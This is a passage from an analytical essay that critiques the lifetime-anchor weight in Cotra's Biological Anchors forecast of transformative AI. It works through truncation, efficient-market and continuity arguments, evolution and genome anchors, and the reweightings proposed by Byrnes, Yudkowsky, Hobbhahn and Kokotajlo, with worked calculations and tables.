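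When she got to the weights, though, she described the efficient-markets argument as "almost a factor of ~2 update" against the lifetime anchor. A factor of 2 would mean losing half, but losing 30% is a factor of about 1.4 (1 / 0.7).

The lifetime anchor's median was 1e27, so it would have lost exactly half its probability if Cotra had removed everything below that point. Her rule keeps some of that probability, so it should remove less than half. She didn't explain the figure, but she may have been rounding loosely or adding something for the broader economic arguments she made elsewhere in the report.

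The weight the lifetime anchor must have had before truncation, for truncation to leave it with 5%, comes from dividing each final weight by the share that survived:

Lifetime anchor: 5% / 0.70 = 7.1%

Short horizon: 20% / 0.90 = 22.2%

Everything else, treated as losing nothing: 75%

7.1 / (7.1 + 22.2 + 75) ≈ 6.8%

So truncation reduces a weight of nearly 7% to 5%. If the factor had really been 2, the starting weight would have been about 9%. Both starting weights are well below an even split, so most of the reduction came from Cotra's other judgements.

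This also means that arguments about market efficiency can't change the weight much. With a starting weight of 6.8% and the symmetric curve, the lifetime anchor ends up with about 5.5% if companies' failure to spend more than $1 million is no evidence at all, so that only the probability below 1e23 is removed. It ends up with about 4% if companies would certainly have found and paid for any successful run costing up to $10 billion.

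Truncation matters much more for the shape of the distribution. If the lifetime anchor is right, the symmetric curve gives a 34% chance that $100 million would have been enough, and truncation lowers this to 5%. For $1 billion the chance falls from 42% to 13%, and for $10 billion from 50% to 23%. After these chances are multiplied by the weights, the lifetime anchor's contribution to the probability that $100 million was enough drops from about 2.3 percentage points to less than 0.3.

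This explains why people who expected transformative AI within about five years objected to the rule. They told Cotra that she thought markets were too efficient, and felt that she was ruling out their view before looking at it. She conceded to Filan that she "sort of" was, though "not in an absolute sense". They had a point, because transformative AI could arrive that early only if the training run were cheap, and truncation makes that improbable. If Cotra had removed only the probability below 1e23, the symmetric curve would still give a 17% chance that $100 million was enough, more than three times the chance under her rule.

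### Mispriced companies and a sudden jump

Cotra also argued more generally that the lifetime anchor contradicts the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that an asset's price already reflects the available information about it. If a few hundred million dollars could buy a transformative model, AI companies and everything that goes into AI research would be worth vastly more than investors were paying for them.

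This is good evidence about what investors believed but weaker evidence about AI, because a price can only reflect information that somebody has. In 1900, for example, the price of land with uranium under it did not reflect nuclear power, even though no trader had made a mistake. The efficient-market hypothesis does suggest that anyone who puts a high probability on the lifetime anchor is claiming to know something that investors don't, and it seems fair to ask them what it is. This gives outsiders a reason not to be confident in cheap transformative AI, but little reason to think it impossible.

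Her other general argument was that technology tends to improve continuously. By her estimate, machine learning was adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the world economy. A transformative model would add hundreds of trillions, about a thousand times more, and raise the economy's growth from around 3% a year to around 30%. If such a model was only one affordable training run away, growth would jump to that rate without passing through 5% or 10% first. Cotra expected that AI would already be adding much more value if the hypothesis were correct, though she didn't think progress was always continuous or markets always efficient.

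The argument about spending has a gap, because companies can't know in advance that a $100 million training run will produce a transformative model. Continuity fills this gap. If progress is continuous, a $1 million run should produce something impressive and profitable, and a $10 million run something more so. Each success would give companies a reason to pay for a larger run. Cotra allowed for this when she wrote that she would expect companies to have trained either a transformative model or at least some with a massive economic impact. The lack of such products in 2020 is better evidence than the lack of a $100 million run, because companies had trained many models costing up to $1 million, and anybody could see what they were worth.

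How much this counts against the lifetime anchor depends on where in the anchor's range the compute requirement lies. If 3e23 FLOP had been enough, AlphaStar's training compute would have been within a factor of three of what was needed to transform the world economy, and it is hard to believe that nobody would have noticed. If the requirement was 1e27 FLOP, companies still needed 10,000 times more compute. They could have scaled up over several years, earning more at each step, without a sudden jump in economic growth. So the argument from continuity mostly counts against the low end of the distribution, which truncation had already removed. Reducing the anchor's weight for the probability lost to truncation, and then again because AI companies look mispriced, uses much the same evidence twice.

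### What unspent money shows

The third step is the weak one. Companies pay for what they expect to work, so the fact that none spent the $100 million shows only that no company with the money expected it to buy a transformative model, and it might still have been enough.

Cotra thought AI companies would have been willing to spend far more than AlphaStar cost "if they had reason to expect substantial profit". In the other half of her model, her forecasts of how much companies would pay for a training run were also conditional. She told Filan that they applied to a world where people believed they had a good shot at a wild new kind of AI system, and that she put the figure at $1 billion at the time they spoke. That condition makes sense for forecasting what a company would pay once the prospect is clear. Truncation also requires that the prospect would already have been clear to somebody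 by 2020.

Companies might also have held back for other reasons. Filan suggested that a $30 billion run would be worth the money only to someone who thought the risk to human survival was low. Cotra replied that she didn't expect the relevant companies to be that altruistic. But she thought people deciding whether to spend a trillion dollars would be "pretty risk averse". Milder caution of the same kind could have kept companies from a $10 billion run.

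Companies had already done training runs of up to about 1e23 FLOP, so the evidence at that scale included the results of those runs as well as the money companies hadn't spent. AlphaStar isn't much of a test, since it only learned to play StarCraft, and nobody would expect it to transform the economy however well it learned. GPT-3 is a better test because it learned from text on nearly every subject. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts GPT-3's training at about 1e23 FLOP as well. It could do many things passably but was nowhere near transformative, which is a real negative result for the methods of the time at that scale.

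Nobody had tried to train a model with 1e25 FLOP, so the evidence at that scale rests entirely on guesses about what companies would have known and done.

Cotra used a similar argument against the genome anchor, and the comparison is instructive. Her example was again a model that masters an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, running on about a tenth of the computation of a mouse's brain. If the genome anchor were right, she calculated, it would need only as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes, and about one hour-long data point for each:

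1e11 FLOP per subjective second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5e8 data points = 2.7e23 FLOP

She estimated that this would cost $2.25 million. No such model existed "despite various attempts", which she took as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. In this case the low price supports her inference, because researchers wanted such a model, had tried to build one, and could easily have paid for it. There had been no comparable attempt to build a transformative model for $100 million.

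Another passage in Cotra's report counts against the efficient-markets argument. She thought it likely that models trained on short-horizon tasks, with techniques very similar to those of 2020, could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people do, or make it much more efficient. Her examples included customer service, routine programming and personal assistance. Five percent of the world's paid work is worth more than a trillion dollars a year. Companies had started on this work. McDonald's had bought a start-up that automated drive-through orders, and a few tools could finish a programmer's line of code, which Cotra called "a little bit useful". But they had clearly not collected most of that trillion. If she was right about the 5%, the technology industry was failing to collect an enormous sum using methods it already had, so it is not very surprising that it also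 failed to collect an even larger sum from methods it didn't yet understand.

Her final numbers don't fit an efficient market either. On the symmetric curve, the lifetime anchor has a weight of 5%, and within it there is a 5% chance that $100 million was enough, for a combined chance of about 0.25%. If transformative AI is worth only $100 trillion a year, a 0.25% chance of it is worth $250 billion a year. Nobody made that $100 million bet, even though an investor who expected to keep just 1% of the proceeds would have stood to gain $2.5 billion a year on average.

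Spending $100 million buys computation but not the knowledge needed to use it. When Cotra said that some amount of computation was enough, she meant enough for researchers who had spent roughly two to five years working out how to use it. An investor who had to choose a training run in July 2020 would have had a much lower chance of success than a quarter of 1%. The gamble was therefore probably a bad one, but the lack of preparation also weakens the argument that companies would already have spent the money, because a run can be affordable and large enough even if nobody is ready to attempt it.

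For the same reason, Cotra's rule is too strict at the bottom. She treated the evidence against anything below 1e23 FLOP as perfect. But a training run of 5e22 FLOP that researchers could have designed by 2024, without any new discovery that would normally take decades, would count as a success for the lifetime anchor by her definition, and its absence in 2020 would not be evidence against it. The evidence against very small amounts, which researchers had been able to afford for years, is stronger than the evidence against amounts close to AlphaStar's, which were new. Leaving a few percent of the probability just below 1e23 would reflect this better, though it would hardly change the totals.

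Companies have since paid for much larger training runs. Google trained its language model PaLM, released in 2022, with about 2.5e24 FLOP, or 25 times what AlphaStar took. Google could have afforded that in 2020 too. It spent more later mostly because it had become more confident that a bigger model would be better. This suggests that companies had spent less earlier because of what they believed, not because of what the money could have achieved.

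The argument still has some force, because large companies employed many of the people best able to judge what an extra factor of ten or a hundred would do, and those companies were reluctant to pay for it. But 50% is too high a probability that somebody would have built transformative AI by 2020 if $100 million had been enough, given that nobody had publicly spent a tenth of that on a training run. It would be more reasonable to end the slope at $100 million instead of $10 billion, which lowers the loss from 35% to 28% on the symmetric curve.

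### If nobody knows the algorithm

Byrnes had a simpler reply in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. In his scenario, companies have not trained a transformative model because nobody has worked out the brain's learning algorithm yet. However cheap the training run would be, he wrote, "People can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist." He also thought that Cotra's reasons for ruling out the smallest amounts of computation did not apply there.

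Byrnes called the resulting situation a massive hardware overhang, meaning that computers are already more than powerful enough and only the software is missing. People can't see this from markets, because investors can't price an algorithm that nobody has thought of, and there may be no profitable intermediate products, since half of a learning algorithm may be useless. AI could add very little to the economy in the year before the algorithm is discovered and a great deal a few years after.

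Byrnes's account of what could happen seems right, and the arguments from efficient markets and continuity are weak objections to it. But it doesn't save the lifetime anchor, because Cotra's window was only a few years. On Byrnes's account, nobody had built the system because it couldn't be built with the methods they had. If the missing algorithm takes until 2045 to find, then no amount of computation near 1e24 FLOP was enough in 2020, and the lifetime anchor was false as Cotra defined it.

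His reply does help the anchor in one case, where nobody knew the algorithm in July 2020 but researchers were going to find it by about 2025. The training run would then fall within Cotra's definition, and it wouldn't matter that companies hadn't already spent the money. How much weight this case deserves depends on how soon the discovery was likely to come. For example, someone who was certain of Byrnes's scenario, and thought the discovery equally likely in any of the 40 years after 2020, would put the chance of it coming in the first five at 5 in 40, or 12.5%. Someone only 40% sure of the scenario would put it at 5%, the same as the report's weight for the anchor. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it shows that a person can take Byrnes's idea quite seriously and still end up with a small weight.

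The affordability argument therefore defeats only the claim that methods known in 2020 could have produced a transformative model in a training run no larger than AlphaStar's. It is some evidence against the same claim for runs costing tens of millions of dollars. It has little force against the claim for a $10 billion run, and Cotra gave it no weight there. It also doesn't count against a cheap run using an algorithm that nobody had found.

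Cotra's model doesn't represent that last possibility well. A discovery made after the first few years would count as algorithmic progress, but Cotra modelled that progress as a steady improvement, in which the computation needed halves every two to three years until it reaches a limit. At one halving every two and a half years, each factor of ten takes about eight years. Getting from the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP down to 1e24 would therefore take more than 80 years, even if the limit allowed it. Byrnes was describing a drop of that size within a few years of one discovery. A reader who expects something like it can't represent it by slightly adjusting the algorithmic trend. They may be tempted to put extra weight on the lifetime anchor instead, but that would also make the assumed date of the discovery earlier.

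## The uncounted cost of finding the learning algorithm

A human is born with a working learning algorithm that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce. The lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP covers one run of that algorithm, from birth to age 32, but not the search that produced it. A company that wanted to train a machine the way a child learns would have to find the algorithm first. Estimates of how much this search would multiply the total computation range from a factor of ten to a factor of 1e17, depending mostly on whether researchers or computers do the searching.

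### What evolution gave the baby

Evolution gave babies some knowledge and a procedure for learning the rest, and a machine would find the knowledge much easier to replace.

Cotra suggested that babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of what faces look like and how human languages are structured, and may expect the world to contain separate objects with edges. She thought researchers might find out by trial and error how to build such knowledge into a model, or the model might catch up by doing a fixed amount of extra learning at the start.

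Catching up would probably take only a modest amount of compute. If a model needed ten extra lifetimes of experience to learn what a baby is born knowing, the total would be about 1e25 FLOP, well within the thousandfold shift that Cotra had already made. A developer could also save the result and start every later run from it. There can't be that much inborn knowledge, because it has to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

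The learning procedure includes how the brain is wired, how its synapses change with experience, and what holds a baby's attention. A machine with a worse procedure needs more computation for everything it learns. The 1e24 figure depends on having a procedure as good as the brain's, and in 2020 nobody had one.

### Why Cotra expected a computer to do the searching

Because SGD had improved so little in decades, Cotra expected researchers to rely on meta-learning, using SGD to search for a model that learns well. They would have to test how well each candidate learns.

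Cotra looked to animals to estimate how long each test of a model's learning ability would take. Many animals can learn things their ancestors never had to do. For example, people train dogs over months to guide the blind or herd sheep. Cotra took this as a sign that natural selection had improved the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. For most of that time, a generation lasted several months or years, so she initially guessed that it could take months or years of subjective time to tell which of two similar models was the better learner.

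There was little direct evidence in 2020. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its input, but Cotra pointed out that these were mostly tasks a person could do from the description alone, in under a minute. She knew of no model that had learned to do something that takes a person several minutes to learn. She attributed this to the models being too small and the horizons too short. That explanation is plausible, but it predicts failure for every experiment anyone could afford, so the failures only weakly support it.

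The record of SGD is evidence that a better algorithm is hard to write, although researchers who can easily collect more data have less reason to look for one. The argument from generations is the weaker of the two main steps. Natural selection works only through animals breeding, but a researcher can compare two learners on a task that takes an afternoon. Cotra partly agreed. She thought it highly plausible that shortcuts would reduce the horizon for meta-learning by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is one reason she gave the medium-horizon hypothesis the largest weight.

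The lifetime figure doesn't include the search for the learning algorithm, but the report accounts for it elsewhere. The long-horizon hypothesis, the genome anchor and the evolution anchor all assume that training has to produce some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning quickly. Together they have 35% of the weight, seven times as much as the lifetime anchor.

### The price of the whole search

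Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying the time since the first neurons evolved by the total rate of computation in all animal brains.

Animals split off from other forms of life about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 1e16 seconds. For a typical ancestor she used a nematode, a tiny worm. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that a nematode's nervous system performs about 1e4 FLOP/s. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive today, and she took the middle of that range as the average population:

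1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

This is 17 orders of magnitude more computation than one upbringing involves. Treating every ancestor as a worm makes little difference to the total, because the seven billion people alive in 2020 added about 7e24 FLOP/s, somewhat less than the worms, and there were no people for nearly all of those 600 million years.

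Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the criticisms of this number. Several critics thought it too low because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. One estimate of that computation runs from 5e27 to 4e29 FLOP or more, which is negligible compared with Cotra's 1e41. Another, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, is 1e60 FLOP. Evolution on Earth may also have been unusually lucky, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where the search succeeded, and one critic thought this could add up to 6 orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt made their own estimate from the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. Assuming the same amount of computation per unit of energy as the human body achieves, they got an upper limit of about 2e40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

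Researchers would almost certainly need far less than 1e41 FLOP to find the learning algorithm, and Cotra gave good reasons for thinking so. On this estimate, evolution did as much computation in a hundredth of a second as AlphaStar's entire training run. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Evolution also used far larger populations than it needed, because their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed. And whether an animal bred was a noisy measure of its intelligence. Cotra left the anchor at 1e41 anyway, partly as a rough allowance for things she hadn't counted, such as the precursors of neurons.

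### The genome anchor's cheaper search

Natural selection adjusted the genome, a compact set of instructions from which a large brain grows, rather than the individual synapses of an adult brain. Cotra based the genome anchor on the idea that researchers might do something similar. The model would do as much computation per second as in the neural network hypotheses, but training would have to set only about 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome.

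She kept the long trials, with a horizon of between one and 32 years and a typical value of about five. A rough version of the calculation, with one five-year trial for each parameter, is:

1e16 FLOP per subjective second × 1.6e8 seconds × 7.5e8 trials ≈ 1e33 FLOP

Cotra's fuller calculation gave a median of 3e33 FLOP. That is about 30,000 times less than the median under the long-horizon hypothesis, where training has to set the parameters of a brain-sized network, but still three billion times the computation a human brain does while growing up.

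Cotra considered two ways to read this hypothesis. Taken literally, it requires researchers to design a model in which each parameter takes part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network. She was "quite skeptical" that they could do this within a few years, because they would have to understand how the genome directs the growth of a brain or invent something equally good without that understanding. The other reading keeps an ordinary network and uses the genome only to estimate how many of the training examples need to be long. She found this reading more compelling, though the absence of a low-compute model that learns new games quickly counted against both.

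### Byrnes's objection to the analogy with evolution

Byrnes objected to the genome anchor in a comment on the draft. He pointed out that people learn a lot during their lives, so an adult brain's abilities aren't limited to what the genome contains. He thought the genome was more like the code that a machine learning researcher writes, together with a few settings such as the size of each correction to the parameters. On this view, the model's parameters correspond to synapses and a whole training run to one life.

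| In biology | In the genome anchor | In Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | The model's trained parameters | The learning algorithm and its settings |
| An adult's synapses | No clear counterpart | The model's trained parameters |
| One lifetime | One trial during training, such as one game | One complete training run |
| Many generations | One complete training run | Many training runs, with researchers changing the design in between |

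The computation needed for the search then depends on how many complete runs researchers need before a design works. Byrnes guessed 10 to 100, and said he wasn't basing this on anything in particular. For comparison, he said that as far as he knew, OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once, after working out good settings from smaller models. A project with no computation to spare can't try every combination of settings, so its researchers run small studies and try to diagnose what happened in each run.

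At 1e24 FLOP per run, 10 to 100 runs would take 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP, which would have cost $100 million to $1 billion at Cotra's 2020 prices. This is less than the 1e27 FLOP she chose as the median for the lifetime anchor, so her estimate already allows for it. Counting 1e27 FLOP for every run, for a total of 1e28 to 1e29, would assume a learner as good as the brain while also including a penalty for not having one.

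Byrnes's analogy seems better than the one behind the genome anchor, mainly because it accounts for what people learn after birth. People have written every widely used learning algorithm so far, including SGD, without having to rerun evolution.

The guess of 10 to 100 runs is less convincing. OpenAI was enlarging a kind of model that already worked at smaller sizes, so GPT-3 shows how few full-sized runs a team may need once it has a good design. But nobody had a design that learned like a child at any size. Ten to 100 runs might be about right for getting such a design to work at full scale, but that guess leaves out the years of research needed to come up with the design.

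Byrnes has since become more confident that intelligence has a fairly simple core. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that this core has yet to be discovered, that the human brain proves it exists, and that using it will take "frighteningly little training compute". Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system from scratch. One of his reasons for expecting simplicity is that the brain's algorithm has to fit into the genome. Cotra used the same fact to estimate how much searching would be necessary. It supports Byrnes only up to a point, because a short algorithm can still be very hard to find. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century and haven't yet extracted an algorithm from it that would do what Byrnes describes.

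### Yudkowsky's moving balance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, took the objection further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. He argues that researchers who invent and train AI programs use computation so differently from evolution that comparing the totals is pointless. He notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would forecast advanced AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available. He rejects the evolution figure on these grounds, and also rejects estimates based on a single brain.

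For people who insist on biological anchors anyway, Yudkowsky suggested thinking of two of them, with the right figure somewhere in between. At the upper end is the computation that evolution used to invent brains, about 1e43 FLOP in his version. At the lower end is the computation it takes to run one brain. (Readers often summarise the lower end as a human childhood. That is a natural translation into Cotra's terms, since a machine that has to learn must run for some time first, but Yudkowsky wrote about running a brain and not about raising a child.)

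Where the figure falls between the two depends on how much people know. He supposed that if researchers had been given an unlimited computer in 1960, the most efficient method they could find might have been a gigantic evolutionary contest between computer programs. Gradient descent is a far more efficient way to find a good program, and he credited it with moving the figure about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain. He expected later discoveries to move it further in the same direction, because people seldom lose knowledge and finding more efficient methods is profitable.

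Yudkowsky is probably right about the direction, but the 5% depends on the speed. Taken literally, a drop of ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2020 would bring the figure from 1e43 to 1e33. At the same pace, it would reach 1e24 in the 2070s. He would certainly reject this calculation. He didn't think anyone could predict when the next big discovery would come, and he described the two-anchor argument as a way for people to make mostly the same errors and get a slightly better answer. But without some estimate of the speed, his argument can't show that the lifetime anchor deserved more than 5% for 2020 methods. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no new paradigm of the kind he seemed to have in mind had appeared by early 2026.

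Cotra's model is fairly similar to his compromise. Most of its probability lies between the lifetime and evolution anchors, and shifts towards lower compute requirements as algorithms improve. She expected this shift to be mostly gradual, while Yudkowsky expected researchers to switch to entirely different methods.

### Computation or researchers' time

The estimates are easier to compare in units of one upbringing:

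| How the algorithm is found | Upbringings' worth of computation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers already have it | 1 | 1e24 |
| Researchers design it and test it in full runs (Byrnes's guess) | 10 to 100 | 1e25 to 1e26 |
| SGD finds it, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes (genome anchor) | 3 billion | 3e33 |
| SGD finds it in a brain-sized network (long horizon) | 100 trillion | 1e38 |
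| A search as costly as natural selection finds it (evolution anchor) | 100 quadrillion | 1e41 |

The large jump in the table comes between the second and third rows, where the search passes from people to a computer. Natural selection can test an idea only by producing an animal that has it, whereas a researcher can reject most ideas after a little thought and many of the others after a small experiment. Even a full-scale test needn't run to age 32. Frank's vocabulary records show that children get better at learning new words before they are three, so researchers could probably abandon a machine that showed no such improvement after three years of experience.

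More computation is also a poor substitute for knowing how to use it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. He suggests that its designers would have done better to train one large neural network, if anyone had known at the time how to get better results that way.

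Researchers need computation for experiments, and they would need a lot if a new algorithm showed its advantages only at full scale. Suppose they had to do 100 full runs one after another within five years. Each run could take about 18 days, so the machine would have to go through 32 years of experience at over 600 times human speed. That requires about 6e17 FLOP/s, which a large company could have paid for. The harder problem is that no parent or teacher could keep up with a machine running at that speed, so nearly all of its experience would have to come from recordings or simulations. Cotra noted the same difficulty for long-horizon training.

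On balance, the search seems to require mainly researchers' time, with a moderate amount of computation for experiments. If so, it hardly changes the lifetime anchor's estimate. Cotra was estimating the computation for the successful training run, so strictly speaking the failed runs before it don't count. The search does affect the anchor's weight, because researchers would have had to find the algorithm within the two to five years that she allowed, and in 2020 nobody could point to a project that was close.

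If researchers can't find the algorithm themselves and have to use meta-learning, the search is the training run, so all of its computation counts towards the requirement. The total would probably be far above the lifetime anchor's range, in which case the anchor would be wrong and one of the hypotheses with a larger requirement would be right. It therefore makes little sense to correct the lifetime anchor by adding the computation of billions of upbringings to its 1e24 FLOP. The weight given to the anchor should instead reflect the doubt about whether researchers will find the algorithm themselves, and when.

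## Forecasters who wanted more weight, and what it would change

Some readers of the report thought transformative AI would take less computation than Cotra expected. Their arguments contain three separate claims, and only the first is about the 5%:

- The lifetime anchor is likelier to be right for 2020 methods than Cotra thought. Marius Hobbhahn gave it 10% in one version of her model and 16% in another.
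- Training takes less computation than she thought, whichever anchor is right. Daniel Kokotajlo argued for this.
- Researchers will eventually find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and one upbringing's worth of computation will then be enough. Byrnes assumed this for the sake of argument, and Yudkowsky expected progress in roughly that direction.

Forecasters who expect a new algorithm should give it a separate probability and date, because the lifetime anchor's weight covers only 2020 methods and a few years of work. Cotra expected people to disagree about the weights. She thought the split between the hypotheses depended more on intuitions that differ from person to person than did the question of whether evolution's amount of computation would be enough.

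### Hobbhahn's new weights

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model with inputs he thought were more accurate.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
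| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Model's computation per second, compared with a brain | 10 times | About a third | A tenth |
| Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Computation per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
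| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

Hobbhahn also gave a personal estimate with a median of 2041, which allowed for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out. The dates are for when somebody could afford the training run, and he guessed that building the system and putting it to work would take up to four more years.

Hobbhahn's best guess and his aggressive version both leave 10% for "none of these", as Cotra did. He cut the combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors from 20% to 4% because he found it implausible to translate bytes of genome into parameters and thought gradient descent was far more efficient than evolution. In his best guess, five of the 16 points this freed went to the lifetime anchor. In the aggressive version, the lifetime anchor gained 11 points, but the short-horizon hypothesis gained 20.

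Two of Hobbhahn's reasons bear on the lifetime anchor. He called Cotra's update against the view that companies could already afford enough computation for transformative AI "too radical", because he could imagine a model like GPT-5, or a later version of DeepMind's many-purpose model Gato, being transformative, though this wasn't his median expectation. He also thought that people, unlike machines, have to learn from one stream of experience and on a tight energy budget. He expected that people could manage with smaller brains and less computation if they could learn from more data or learn many things in parallel.

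Rejecting truncation completely would only bring the weight back to about 7%, so the rest of the increase has to come from a different view of learning. Hobbhahn's point about human constraints supports the small-model route to the lifetime anchor, since it suggests that a machine could match a person with much less computation per second. It doesn't support the other route, a large model that learns from as little data as a child, because the machines he describes make up for their smaller size with more data.

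A LessWrong writer gave the lifetime anchor much more weight, using a simpler starting point. The writer treated evolution's 1e41 FLOP as a loose upper limit and spread 85% of the probability evenly over the 17 or so orders of magnitude between the largest training runs of the time and that limit. Each order of magnitude got about 5%, and the lifetime anchor covers roughly five of them, so it got 25%.

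That is a reasonable first guess for somebody with no view about machine learning, but it isn't directly comparable with Cotra's 5%. The 25% is the probability that the requirement lies between about 1e24 and 1e29 FLOP, and other hypotheses in her model also give that range some probability. On the symmetric curves used earlier for truncation, the short-horizon hypothesis contributes about 5 percentage points below 1e29 FLOP and the lifetime anchor contributes 2 to 3, so Cotra's comparable figure is at least 7%. Applying her truncation rule to the flat spread also lowers the 25% to about 20%. The two figures then differ by a factor of two to three, and the evidence about how much data machines need seems strong enough to justify lowering the probability by that much.

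### What the weight can do by itself

Changing one weight has a limited effect on the forecast:

change in the chance of TAI by some year = (new weight − old weight) × (chance under the lifetime anchor − average chance under the hypotheses that lose weight)

Raising the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to 16% adds at most 11 percentage points to the probability of transformative AI by that year. It adds the full 11 only if transformative AI is certain by then under the lifetime anchor and has no chance under the hypotheses that lose weight.

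Suppose a company would pay $10 billion for a training run in 2032, when Cotra's model reaches 10%. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years from 1e17 FLOP in 2020, that buys about 3e28 FLOP. Her assumptions about algorithmic progress lower the lifetime anchor's median from 1e28 to about 1e27 FLOP by then. The run would use 30 times the median, but the distribution is so wide that its chance of success would be only about 60%, compared with 50% for a run at the median.

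At a weight of 5%, the lifetime anchor then supplies 3 of the 10 points. The other 7 come from the remaining 95% of the weight, at an average chance of 7.4%. If the extra weight comes from everything else in proportion:

16% × 60% + 84% × 7.4% ≈ 15.8%

For 2052, Cotra's median, the table makes the most generous assumption possible, that the lifetime anchor would make transformative AI certain by then.

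| Weight on the lifetime anchor | Chance by 2032 | Chance by 2052 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 47% |
| 5% (Cotra) | 10% | 50% |
| 10% (Hobbhahn's best guess) | 13% | 53% |
| 16% (Hobbhahn's aggressive version) | 16% | 56% |

Cotra's probability rises by 40 points between 2032 and 2052, or about 2 points a year. Six extra points therefore move the median about three years earlier, to 2049, and three extra points move it by a little over one year. Taking all 11 points from "none of these" and the evolution anchor has the largest possible effect, but it moves the median by only five or six years. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the hypotheses was right, so taking weight from "none of these" removes no probability of arrival this century.

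The weight matters more for the early years of the forecast. A 16% chance by 2032 is noticeably different from a 10% chance, though most of the 10% would remain without the lifetime anchor.

### How Hobbhahn got to 2036

Hobbhahn's medians are 16 and 20 years earlier than Cotra's, so the lifetime anchor can account for only a small part of the difference. His change to model size did much more. In his best guess, the model runs on about a third of the brain's computation instead of ten times as much. By the formula for the neural network hypotheses, that lowers the training requirement by a factor of:

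10^(1.5 × 1.8) ≈ 500

The 1.5 is the reduction in orders of magnitude, and the 1.8 is the sum of 1 for computation per second and 0.8, the exponent for data. In the aggressive version, the factor is about 4,000. Before truncation, the short-horizon median drops from 1e31 FLOP to 2e28, or to 2.5e27 in the aggressive version. The aggressive figure is below the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, 1e28, so moving weight from one hypothesis to the other would hardly change the forecast.

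Faster algorithmic progress has a similar effect. By 2036, Hobbhahn's best-guess rate divides the requirement by at least 1,000, whereas Cotra's slowest and fastest rates divide it by about 24 and 256. The smaller model lowers the medium-horizon median from 3e34 to 6e31, and dividing that by 1,000 gives 6e28. This moves the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has 35% of the weight, most of the way to where Cotra put the lifetime anchor in 2020.

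Hobbhahn's only change towards later dates was to assume slower hardware progress, and he later withdrew it. He had used the trend for 32-bit arithmetic, but AI chips had moved to less precise number formats and specialised circuits, which improved faster. By December 2023 he thought even the aggressive version was too cautious, and his median was 2030 or earlier. He wrote that Kokotajlo had consistently shown better intuitions about dates than he had.

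### Kokotajlo's extra trillion

Kokotajlo's main argument is about the whole range of requirements. Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) imagines that in 2016 every computer suddenly becomes a trillion times faster, with memory to match. Instead of training AlphaStar with 1e23 FLOP, DeepMind trains something with 1e35. He then asks what researchers could build by the end of 2020, using only the ideas of those years, and describes five projects:

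- A game-playing model the size of a human brain gets as much practice on each of 30,000 games as AlphaStar had on StarCraft. This takes about a tenth of the budget.
- A model with 1e17 parameters learns from the world's text, audio and video. Its developers then organise many copies of it into a bureaucracy, in which some copies split up a task, others do the pieces and others check the results.
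- Researchers simulate evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for this is 1e41 FLOP, so they must be a million times more efficient than nature, for instance by breeding directly for intelligence.
- Engineers test thousands of automatically generated designs in very detailed simulations.
- Researchers build a simulated brain from a rough scan, let it run for a year, and keep adjusting the set-up until one of the brains learns something.

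Kokotajlo put the chance that at least one such project would be transformative at 90%. Before allowing for his own fallibility and the views of others, he would have said 99%. The median of Cotra's distribution is roughly 1e35 FLOP, which amounts to an answer of 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that a reader who answered 80% should have a median around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra's.

This is a good way to test the distribution because it is easier to judge what a fixed amount of computation could do than to guess how much an imagined system would need. The test makes 50% look low to enthusiasts and cautious readers alike, but five projects are less reassuring than they sound because they could all fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of good training environments.

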